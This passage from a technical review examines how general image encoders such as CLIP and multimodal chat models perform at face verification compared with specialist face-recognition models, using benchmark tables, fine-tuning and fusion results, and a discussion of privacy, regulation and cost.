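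The network trained on text was no more robust than the one trained on labels. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a network on the images from a captioned collection and used the captions only to look up class names. This network performed much like a CLIP model trained on the same collection. They conclude that the diversity of the training images causes nearly all of CLIP's robustness.

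If this applies to faces, a developer could get the same benefit from a varied face collection without any captions. But the unfamiliar images in these experiments were sketches, artworks and photographs from unusual angles, with no added noise or blur. The networks trained on the Flickr text also reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet at best, so a larger model might behave differently. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

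### Zero-shot face verification

*Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets* (2023) was an early test of CLIP models as zero-shot face recognisers. Sony and colleagues later benchmarked 41 general-purpose models on six biometric tasks. For face verification, they used only each model's image encoder and did no training on faces. The table gives the true match rate at a false match rate of 1% for five of these models. BLIP-2 connects an image encoder to a language model, ALIGN resembles CLIP, and DINOv2 was trained on images without text.

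| Encoder | LFW | CFP-FP | CPLFW | AgeDB, 5 years apart | AgeDB, 30 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H | 96.77% | 64.71% | 35.67% | 58.23% | 20.83% |
| BLIP-2 (6.7b) | 96.27% | 87.46% | 43.33% | 63.33% | 16.40% |
| CLIP-L (336 pixels) | 91.73% | 86.20% | 33.67% | 64.40% | 21.03% |
| ALIGN | 50.67% | 27.97% | 5.93% | 19.53% | 3.83% |
| DINOv2-Large | 31.30% | 11.20% | 5.10% | 13.17% | 1.40% |

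OpenCLIP-H, a public model that follows CLIP's method, has the best LFW score. But it rejects almost two thirds of genuine pairs with large differences in pose, and almost four fifths of genuine pairs taken 30 years apart. DINOv2-Large does hardly better than chance across a 30-year gap, since an encoder that assigned scores at random would accept 1% of genuine pairs at this threshold.

Balanced accuracy makes these results look much better. *FRoundation* (Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, 2024) reports 79.80% accuracy for the same CLIP-L model on the 30-year pairs, compared with a true match rate of 21.03% in the table. The image preparation may have differed, but most of the gap probably comes from using different measures.

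"Zero-shot" means that the encoders had no training in face recognition, but they may still have seen the same people during training. LFW and CFP show mostly public figures, whose captioned photographs are common on the web. The results could be lower for private individuals, who are most of the travellers at a border gate.

Sony and colleagues see the results as evidence that language-guided training is effective. The low LFW scores of the four DINOv2 models (24.7% to 31.3%) are consistent with this, but Chettaoui and colleagues point out that DINOv2's developers blurred identifiable faces in its training images, which could explain the scores just as well. Training with text also does not guarantee high scores, as ALIGN's results show. InternVL3-38B, a multimodal model with 38 billion parameters, scores only 47.50% on LFW, while a CLIP model with 0.15 billion scores 89.23%.

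Not all the models in the benchmark provide independent evidence. LLaVA-1.5, a chat model built on CLIP's image encoder, matches CLIP-L almost exactly on every test. Four of the five BLIP-2 versions also have nearly identical scores.

### Specialist encoders at the same threshold

The benchmark includes no models trained specifically for face recognition. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, a second study by Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), compares such models with foundation models at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. They cropped LFW photographs to three sizes, the largest of which includes hair, shoulders and background. They also tested tightly cropped WebFace images of 50,000 people, which did not overlap with the face recognition models' training data.

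| Encoder | LFW, 112 pixels | LFW, 160 pixels | LFW, 250 pixels | WebFace, 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H | 64.97% | 76.83% | 81.73% | 32.58% |
| CLIP-L (336 pixels) | 63.49% | 68.97% | 70.68% | 30.86% |
| BLIP-2 (6.7b) | 78.85% | 82.04% | 41.92% | 50.21% |
| ArcFace | 98.86% | 99.14% | 32.88% | 98.67% |
| AdaFace | 99.09% | 99.27% | 77.31% | 99.29% |

On tightly cropped faces, specialised face recognition models are far ahead. AdaFace would accept at least 99.09% of these genuine LFW pairs at a false match rate of 1%, because relaxing the threshold to reach that rate cannot lower the share accepted. OpenCLIP-H accepts 96.77% at the same rate, but that figure comes from the standard selection of 6,000 LFW pairs, so the comparison is approximate.

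The LFW scores probably overstate how well the general encoders recognise faces. This test uses every possible pair, and LFW has 530 photographs of George W. Bush, which form 140,185 of the 242,257 genuine pairs (58%). The score therefore depends heavily on how well an encoder recognises one very famous man. On the WebFace faces, the general encoders score about 30 points lower than on LFW, while the specialists' scores barely change.

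Wider crops help OpenCLIP-H and CLIP-L. Sony and colleagues attribute this to context such as hair, ears and shoulders. Some of that context is a poor guide to identity. Two photographs from one press conference may share a suit and backdrop, but a traveller rarely wears the clothes from their passport photograph. Specialist face-recognition models lose accuracy on the widest crop because they were trained on tightly cropped images, but an alignment step easily corrects this.

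The gap depends on how the images are prepared. For the same CLIP-L model on IJB-C, again at 1 in 10,000, this study reports a true match rate of 87.33%, while Chettaoui and colleagues report 43.68%. Looser cropping may account for some of the difference. The specialist models do slightly worse in this study than elsewhere. AdaFace scores 95.38%, while Kim and colleagues reported 97.39% for a version trained on fewer photographs.

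### Fine-tuning on faces

A general encoder may be more useful as a starting point for training than as a finished recogniser. Chettaoui and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 on labelled faces with the CosFace loss. They used LoRA, the low-rank correction that PETALface also uses, to train only 1.5 million weights in the large networks and leave about 300 million frozen. For comparison, they trained vision transformers from scratch on the same faces. The table gives true match rates on IJB-C at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

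| Labelled training faces | Network size | From scratch | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Large | not applicable | 7.84% | 44.69% |
| 82,425 images of 1,000 people | Small | 1.08% | 51.32% | 51.01% |
| 490,623 images of 10,000 people | Small | 36.77% | 69.50% | 67.45% |
| 490,623 images of 10,000 people | Large | 62.51% | 84.45% | 83.12% |
| WebFace4M, 4 million images | Small | 95.62% | 85.13% | 85.63% |
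| WebFace4M, 4 million images | Large | 94.79% | 94.79% | 93.40% |

Starting from a general encoder adds about 50 points when the training data covers only 1,000 people. With WebFace4M, large networks gain no advantage from it and small ones lose about 10 points. ArcFace trained on WebFace4M does better than any of them, at 96.77%. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* lists why this advantage fades as a question for future research.

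The gains on small datasets may be partly due to a weak baseline. Vision transformers learn poorly from little data, so a convolutional network like ArcFace's would have been a stronger baseline. In the comparison of small networks, the CLIP model also has 86 million weights, about four times as many as the other two.

The large DINOv2 and CLIP models are 37 points apart before fine-tuning but within 1.4 points after fine-tuning on either dataset. Pretraining on captions, or even on recognisable faces, therefore matters little once the encoder is trained with identity labels. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that varied images matter more than text.

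### Fine-tuning on synthetic faces

*IJCB-AFMFR 2026* (Chettaoui, Ozgur and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested how best to adapt CLIP using only computer-generated faces. Twenty-eight teams registered and four submitted models. All teams used the same CLIP network and could train on either 3 million images of 35,000 artificial people or 250,000 images of 5,000 artificial people. The table shows results for the larger set, including two versions that the organisers trained.

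| Method | Weights trained | IJB-C, TMR at 1 in 10,000 | TinyFace, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | None | 44.69% | 34.71% |
| Organisers | Final projection layer | 73.39% | 44.64% |
| Organisers | LoRA, rank 16 | 86.39% | 62.79% |
| Idiap | LoRA, rank 256 | 89.83% | 65.50% |
| DMSTI-Neurotechnology | Whole network | 92.48% | 65.18% |

Accuracy on IJB-C rises with the number of trainable parameters. The organisers' rank-16 version did slightly better with 250,000 images (87.77%) than with 3 million, which suggests that a rank-16 update is too small to benefit from more data. This may also be why the small networks in the earlier study fell behind on WebFace4M. But the teams also chose different losses and augmentations, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

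Retraining the whole network is riskier when data are scarce. With the smaller dataset, DMSTI-Neurotechnology's model accepted 60.49% of genuine IJB-C pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, compared with 76.50% for the organisers' version. Two of the eight submissions, both from other teams, were no better than unadapted CLIP.

Fine-tuning also left differences between demographic groups. Unadapted CLIP's accuracy ranged from 68.98% on Indian faces to 79.32% on white faces. The accuracy of DMSTI-Neurotechnology's best model ranged from 89.78%, on Asian faces, to 95.08%. The gap in accuracy narrowed, but the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest grew from 1.49 to 2.08.

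### Evidence from poor-quality faces

TinyFace is the closest test of these encoders on degraded images. Unadapted CLIP finds the right person in only 34.71% of searches, although its training images include many small and blurry ones. Fine-tuning raises this to about 65%, still below the 71.11% that Kim and colleagues reported for ArcFace trained on WebFace4M. The evaluations may differ in detail, but they show no sign that CLIP's broad training gives it an advantage on low-resolution faces.

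These results cannot show how much accuracy CLIP loses because of low resolution, since it is already weak on good photographs. None of the face studies described here adds noise, fog or defocus blur under controlled conditions, as OODFace does, so they do not show that robustness in recognising objects carries over to recognising people. A suitable test would run a fine-tuned CLIP model on OODFace's images and compare it with a specialised face-recognition model that has the same accuracy on clean images, as measuring effective robustness requires.

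Such a test should also include the model before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning could make CLIP better at faces while reducing the breadth that made it attractive. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros (2025), in *Trade-offs in Cross-Domain Generalization of Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Biometric Applications*, warn that CLIP models fine-tuned for biometric tasks may lose some of their ability to generalise.

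### Combining a general encoder with a specialist

An operator could also keep the face specialist and add a general encoder beside it. Score-level fusion combines the two similarity scores of each pair, for example as a weighted average:

$$s=w\,s_{\text{face}}+(1-w)\,s_{\text{general}}$$

Fusion helps when the two encoders make different mistakes. If AdaFace gives a genuine pair a low score because of the pose, a general encoder that recognises the hairline may lift the average score above the threshold.

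Sony and colleagues tested fusion on IJB-C and on the part of IJB-S that compares still photographs with each other. The table shows true match rates at three false match rates.

| Encoders | IJB-C, 1 in 10,000 | IJB-C, 1 in a million | IJB-S stills, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 95.06% | 83.05% | 91.74% |
| ArcFace and CLIP-L | 95.86% | 83.86% | 86.95% |
| ArcFace and BLIP-2 | 96.54% | 85.89% | 91.89% |
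| AdaFace | 95.38% | 73.17% | 92.23% |
| AdaFace and CLIP-L | 96.13% | 82.81% | 89.00% |
| AdaFace and BLIP-2 | 96.79% | 85.81% | 92.31% |

The largest gain, from 73.17% to 85.81%, mostly makes up for AdaFace's unusually low score at the strictest threshold. ArcFace alone scores 83.05% at that threshold, and adding BLIP-2 raises its score by 2.8 points. These thresholds are also uncertain, because a false match rate of one in a million corresponds to only about 16 of IJB-C's impostor pairs.

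At a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, the best fused score is 96.79%, below the 97.39% that Kim and colleagues reported for AdaFace alone. Part of the gain from fusion may therefore come from compensating for image preparation that suited AdaFace poorly. An operator should check the cropping before paying to run a second, much larger network.

On IJB-S, adding CLIP-L lowers the scores of the two specialist models by 4.8 and 3.2 points, because CLIP-L does poorly on these images. Adding BLIP-2 raises them by less than 0.2 points. The comparison leaves out IJB-S's surveillance video, so it doesn't show whether fusion helps with distant, blurred faces.

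Fusion may be more useful where specialist face networks have little suitable training data. The Idiap research institute's ArtFace project combines embeddings from a fine-tuned CLIP and an adapted face network to identify sitters in historical portraits (Idiap, *Foundation Models* page).

### Adding text to a poor image

Because CLIP places text and images in the same space, a system could also combine a blurred face with a description such as "man in his sixties with a scar on his chin". A witness's description may include details that the camera missed. If a model writes the description from the same blurred image, the text, like a restored face, cannot add information about who the person is. Such a description might still help a weak encoder use what the image contains, but a wrong guess about the scar would point to the wrong person.

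The 2026 competition allowed teams to use CLIP's text encoder, but every submitted model recognised faces with the image encoder alone. One team, STYK IITJ, used text during training, through an extra loss term meant to preserve the meaning of CLIP's embeddings. With the larger dataset, its model scored 61.88% on TinyFace, slightly below the 62.79% of the organisers' version without text. The two models also differed in which layers they trained, so it's unclear from this result whether the text helped or hurt. The team could test this by training the same model again without the text term.

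## Asking a multimodal chat model whether two faces match

A developer who uses CLIP to recognise faces still compares two embeddings and sets a threshold. With a multimodal chat model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the user supplies two photographs and a question, and the model replies in words. Kang and colleagues tried this on corrupted faces, and the best model they tested got nearly every pair right, though that result is much less certain than it looks.

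### From two embeddings to one answer

In a typical open chat model, an image encoder turns each photograph into a long sequence of vectors, and a small network converts these into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes both faces together with the question, so it can compare details such as the noses directly. A face encoder instead compresses each face into 512 numbers without using any information about the other face.

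A yes-or-no answer, however, gives the operator no threshold to adjust. Suppose a bank finds that the model answers "yes" for 2% of impostor pairs and wants to lower that rate. If the bank were comparing embeddings, it would raise the threshold. It can reword the question to the chat model, but it cannot predict how the new wording will change the error rates.

An operator can get a score in two ways. One is to ask for a number, for instance from 0 to 100. The other requires access to the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers:

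$$s=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.3, then s is 0.67, and a bank that requires 0.9 would reject the pair. Neither kind of score is automatically calibrated, so a reply of 90 does not mean that 90% of such pairs show the same person.

### OODFace's test of four chat models

Kang and colleagues applied their 20 corruptions to faces and asked two commercial and two open models whether two faces belonged to the same person. The models had to reply with 1 for yes or 0 for no. The prompt refers to the faces "in the image", so the two photographs were probably side by side in one picture.

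| Model | Access | Accuracy | Correct answers, if there were 98 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Commercial | 98.98% | 97 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | Commercial | 87.76% | 86 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Open | 52.04% | 51 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Open | 50.00% | 49 |

The open models output 0 for almost every pair. Always outputting 0 gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test, because it gets every impostor pair right and every genuine pair wrong.

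The paper's sections on this test do not give the number of pairs, but the scores suggest it was small. All four scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 98, and the only other totals below 1,000 that fit are multiples of 98. The standard 6,000 LFW pairs don't fit, since no whole number out of 6,000 rounds to 87.76%. This is an inference from the rounding, and a much larger test could also produce these scores. If there were 98 pairs, GPT-4o-mini made one mistake, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 94% to 100%. The test would also have been too small to include each of the 100 combinations of corruption and severity even once.

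OODFace gives two conflicting figures for AdaFace's average accuracy on corrupted LFW faces, but both lie inside that interval. The comparison also depends on severity, because GPT-4o-mini's score is slightly below AdaFace's accuracy on the mildest corruptions and far above its accuracy on the strongest. Kang and colleagues do not break down the chat models' results by severity or report a specialist model's score on the same pairs. They also don't report the chat models' accuracy on clean faces, so readers can't calculate how much corruption lowered their accuracy.

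A test of this size provides very little evidence about security. With 49 impostor pairs, a model that made no mistakes could still have a false match rate of up to about 6%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a model would have to judge about 30,000 impostor pairs without a mistake.

The chat models, like CLIP, may have scored higher because the people pictured are famous. A chat model that recognises the same president in both images can answer correctly without comparing the faces. Repeating the test with consenting people who have no photographs online would show how much of the score depends on fame.

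The 98.98% also looks surprisingly high next to an earlier result. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that measured 93.50% for ChatGPT on LFW without added corruption. The two tests may have used different models and prompts, but easy pairs would explain the higher score just as well as a better model would.

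Noise may still harm chat models less than it harms face encoders. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) measured how corruptions affect open vision-language models on tasks other than face matching. For InternVL3.5-8B at high severity, the most harmful were zoom blur, elastic distortion and enlarging a shrunken image. No type of noise is among the five most harmful corruptions for that model or for Gemma3-12B at any severity, whereas noise is the most harmful corruption for OODFace's face encoders. But the fine details that distinguish two similar people may disappear well before a model fails to recognize what a picture shows.

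### Larger tests on ordinary photographs

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tests 27 open models on standard sets of face pairs, asking whether the two images show the same person. The table compares four of the best with a specialist 50-layer face recognition model trained with the AdaFace loss.

| Model | LFW | CFP-FP | CPLFW | AgeDB-30 |
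|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.28% | 86.93% | 75.28% | 66.03% |
| Valley2 | 92.93% | 84.33% | 74.55% | 60.75% |
| FaceLLM-8B | 90.65% | 80.06% | 73.50% | 53.38% |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.92% | 79.20% | 72.30% | 52.27% |
| Specialist | 99.83% | 98.27% | 92.08% | 98.28% |

On LFW, the best chat model makes about 400 mistakes in 6,000 pairs, compared with 10 for the specialist model. Twelve of the 27 chat models score below 55%, including two models related to the LLaVA-NeXT model in OODFace and a smaller InternVL2.5. Corruption may therefore explain little of the open models' failure in OODFace.

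Larger models are not reliably better. InternVL3 improves on LFW from 87.92% at 8 billion parameters to 90.10% at 38 billion, but Qwen2.5-VL falls from 89.48% at 7 billion to 79.32% at 32 billion. Training on faces helps somewhat. FaceLLM-8B, a version of InternVL3 fine-tuned for face tasks, beats the 8-billion-parameter original on all four sets.

These scores may understate what chat models can do, because the benchmark used cropped faces, which also disadvantaged CLIP. Yes-or-no answers can hide some ability too. A model that outputs "no" whenever two faces look very different in age would score close to 50% on AgeDB-30, even if it detected slightly more similarity in the genuine pairs.

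*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) avoided this problem by asking for a likelihood from 0 to 100. It reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. On IJB-C, this rate was 5.13% for FaceLLM-8B and 8.54% for Qwen2-VL-7B. On RFW, a set with equal numbers of pairs from four ethnic groups, the rates were 29.46% and 34.39%, respectively.

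An adjustable threshold did little to help the models on RFW. Qwen2-VL-7B's error rate was about the same as when it could answer only yes or no, when it got 32% of pairs wrong. Öztürk and colleagues attribute the much better IJB-C results to averaging. That test supplies an average of about 20 images or video frames per person, and they averaged the scores of all possible pairs. A gate that compares one camera image with one passport photograph has only one score, so it cannot use this method.

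The specialist model in the yes-or-no benchmark scored 98.40% on RFW, but this comparison is a little unfair to the chat models because the specialist was trained on MS-Celeb photographs, and RFW is drawn from the same collection. A version trained only on synthetic faces scored 83.40%, still well above the best chat model's 69.54%.

There is less evidence on commercial models. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini averaged 90.0% accuracy on BFW, another demographically balanced set, with a range from 80.1% for Asian women to 94.5% for Black women and white men. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but used multiple-choice questions across 14 face-related tasks. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel point out that such scores can't be compared with ordinary verification accuracy, because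 a question may show several images and offer several answers.

### A claim to beat the specialists

In August 2026, Estrada-Real and colleagues tested 15 newer open models on 3,200 pairs and kept the best four: Gemma4-31B, InternVL3-8B, Ovis2.6-30B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each then rated 200,000 LFW pairs from 0 to 1 and wrote a justification.

Estrada-Real and colleagues also combined the models: two rate a pair independently, and a third makes the final decision. In the fullest version, the third model receives both scores, both justifications and the photographs. They report that this version is more accurate than both the individual chat models and specialised face recognition models.

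LFW is too easy to establish such a lead, because the ranking depends on a small number of pairs, some of which may be labelled with the wrong name. The choice of pairs may also favour models that can identify famous people, since about 58,000 of 100,000 randomly selected genuine LFW pairs would show George W. Bush. The chat models also received the whole photograph, while the specialist models received a tight crop. The prompt included advice to ignore clothing and background, but the chat models may not have followed it.

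The experiment did not add corruption to the images. A further experiment could run the same combination of models on OODFace's images, using photos of private individuals and running AdaFace on the same pairs. This would test whether adding a second and third model helps when image quality is poor. It may not help if noise causes all three models to make the same errors.

### Infrared and thermal images

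Matching a colour photograph with an infrared one is a better test of how chat models handle unfamiliar images. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) compares several open models with EdgeFace, a small face recognition model trained only on colour photographs, and xEdgeFace, a version adapted to other sensors. The table shows the true match rate at a false match rate of 1% on images of 51 people, with 1,000 genuine and 1,000 impostor pairs for each sensor.

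| Second image | Qwen3-VL-8B | EdgeFace | xEdgeFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near infrared | 85.70% | 100% | 100% |
| Short-wave infrared | 13.00% | 99.50% | 99.80% |
| Thermal | 4.00% | 30.30% | 82.00% |

EdgeFace had no infrared training either, yet it beats Qwen3-VL-8B on all three sensors. Broad training on web images therefore didn't make the chat model more robust to this change than a specialist model. Showing Qwen3-VL-8B one matching and one non-matching example beforehand lowered its score on near infrared to 72.00% and raised it on thermal images to 13.20%.

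The scores cause part of the difficulty. On a second near-infrared collection, Qwen3-VL-8B had an equal error rate of only 2.90%, but it accepted just 35.10% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1%. A likely reason is that chat models tend to repeat a few round numbers. Suppose a model never gives a score above 95 and gives exactly 95 to 2% of impostor pairs. A threshold of 95 accepts that 2%, and any higher threshold rejects every pair, so the model cannot operate at a false match rate of 1%. Öztürk and colleagues found the same limit. One of their nine models produced only two different scores, and only four produced enough different scores to be tested at a false match rate of 0.1%.

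### VerLM and its explanations

An explanation could help an officer notice that a model has misread a poor image. In *VerLM*, Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to compare two faces and explain its decision. A face encoder turns each photograph into an embedding, and a trained layer converts both embeddings into sequences of vectors. The sequences, with a separator between them, then pass through a further layer meant to bring out differences. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, writes the explanation.

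To produce the training texts, Hannan and colleagues had Llama 3.2 describe each face separately. They then gave it both descriptions and the correct answer, and asked for an explanation of why the faces did or did not match. The texts are therefore justifications of a known answer, and need not mention whatever made the faces distinguishable. The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda H$$

where L_CE is lower when VerLM gives a high probability to each word of the training text, H is the average uncertainty about the next word, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Subtracting H encourages varied wording. But it also rewards uncertainty over factual words such as "blue" and "brown", and neither term checks the description against the photograph.

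The evaluation has the same gap. The paper claims that VerLM decides accurately whether two faces match, but it gives no verification accuracy. It reports a score of 0.399 on METEOR, which measures overlap with the reference text, compared with 0.334 for a simpler model. An accuracy figure would need careful interpretation, because about 90% of the image pairs show different people, and a model that always answered "different" would be right about 90% of the time.

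VerLM's published examples show why similar wording is not enough. In one, the reference describes the man in both pictures as bald with blue eyes, but VerLM's description includes dark brown eyes and a slight variation in hairstyle. Another description gives both people a straight nose, then lists nose shape among the differences. VerLM's language model works from face embeddings, and a face encoder learns to ignore changes of hairstyle, so the embeddings may lack the information needed for a correct description.

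Even a correct description might have nothing to do with the model's decision. Estrada-Real and colleagues cite earlier work that gave chat models the score and decision of a face recognition system. The models became more accurate, but their explanations still referred to features that weren't there or that nobody could verify. To test whether an explanation reflects the decision, a researcher could cover a feature that the model mentioned, such as a mole, and check whether its answer changes more than when they cover a feature it didn't mention. Hannan and colleagues leave evaluating faithfulness to future work.

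### Missing answers, privacy and cost

A chat model sometimes gives no usable answer. In the tests by Öztürk and colleagues, between 7,200 and 9,990 of 10,000 IJB-C comparisons produced a valid score, depending on the model. In the infrared tests, Mistral-3.1 and the larger Aya-Vision model gave no usable answer for 6% to 11% of pairs. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues exclude these pairs from the error rates, which can make a model look more accurate than it is, as happened with the commercial services in OODFace.

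The researchers ran these open models on their own hardware. A commercial provider can prohibit biometric uses in its terms, or train its model to refuse questions about who is in a photograph. Such a model might also refuse a harmless request to compare two faces. If the provider replaces the model, the operator would have to measure the error rates again.

Commercial chat models usually require sending both face images to another company. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues left such models out of the infrared tests for this reason, and Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left them out because of the datasets' licences. Kang and colleagues write that they used public datasets and uploaded no private or personally identifiable images, although a face in a public dataset can still identify someone. These restrictions help explain why the best result for a chat model comes from what may be the smallest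 test.

Operators in Europe must also consider the AI Act. Estrada-Real and colleagues note that its provisions for high-risk systems, which include face recognition, cover transparency and human oversight. They add that some remote identification also requires a competent person to verify the result. A fluent explanation does not meet these requirements if it misleads the person verifying the result.

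Chat models are too slow to search a large gallery in this way. The 10,000 IJB-C comparisons took about 20 days per model on an Nvidia H100, a processor built for AI, or about 173 seconds each. With an average of 20 images per person, one comparison involves roughly 400 image pairs, so each pair took around 0.4 seconds. At that speed, the same processor would need nearly five days to compare one face with a gallery of a million. A specialist face recognition model encodes the gallery once, and each new search then needs one embedding and a million short multiplications, which a computer can finish in under a second. Asking the chat model for a written justification would make it slower, and combining three models would add still more time.

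An operator could use the specialist to find the 20 most similar people and have a chat model examine only those, which would take about eight seconds. This might help when the right person is in the list but not at the top. But if noise has pushed that person out of the first 20, the chat model is never given the matching photograph.
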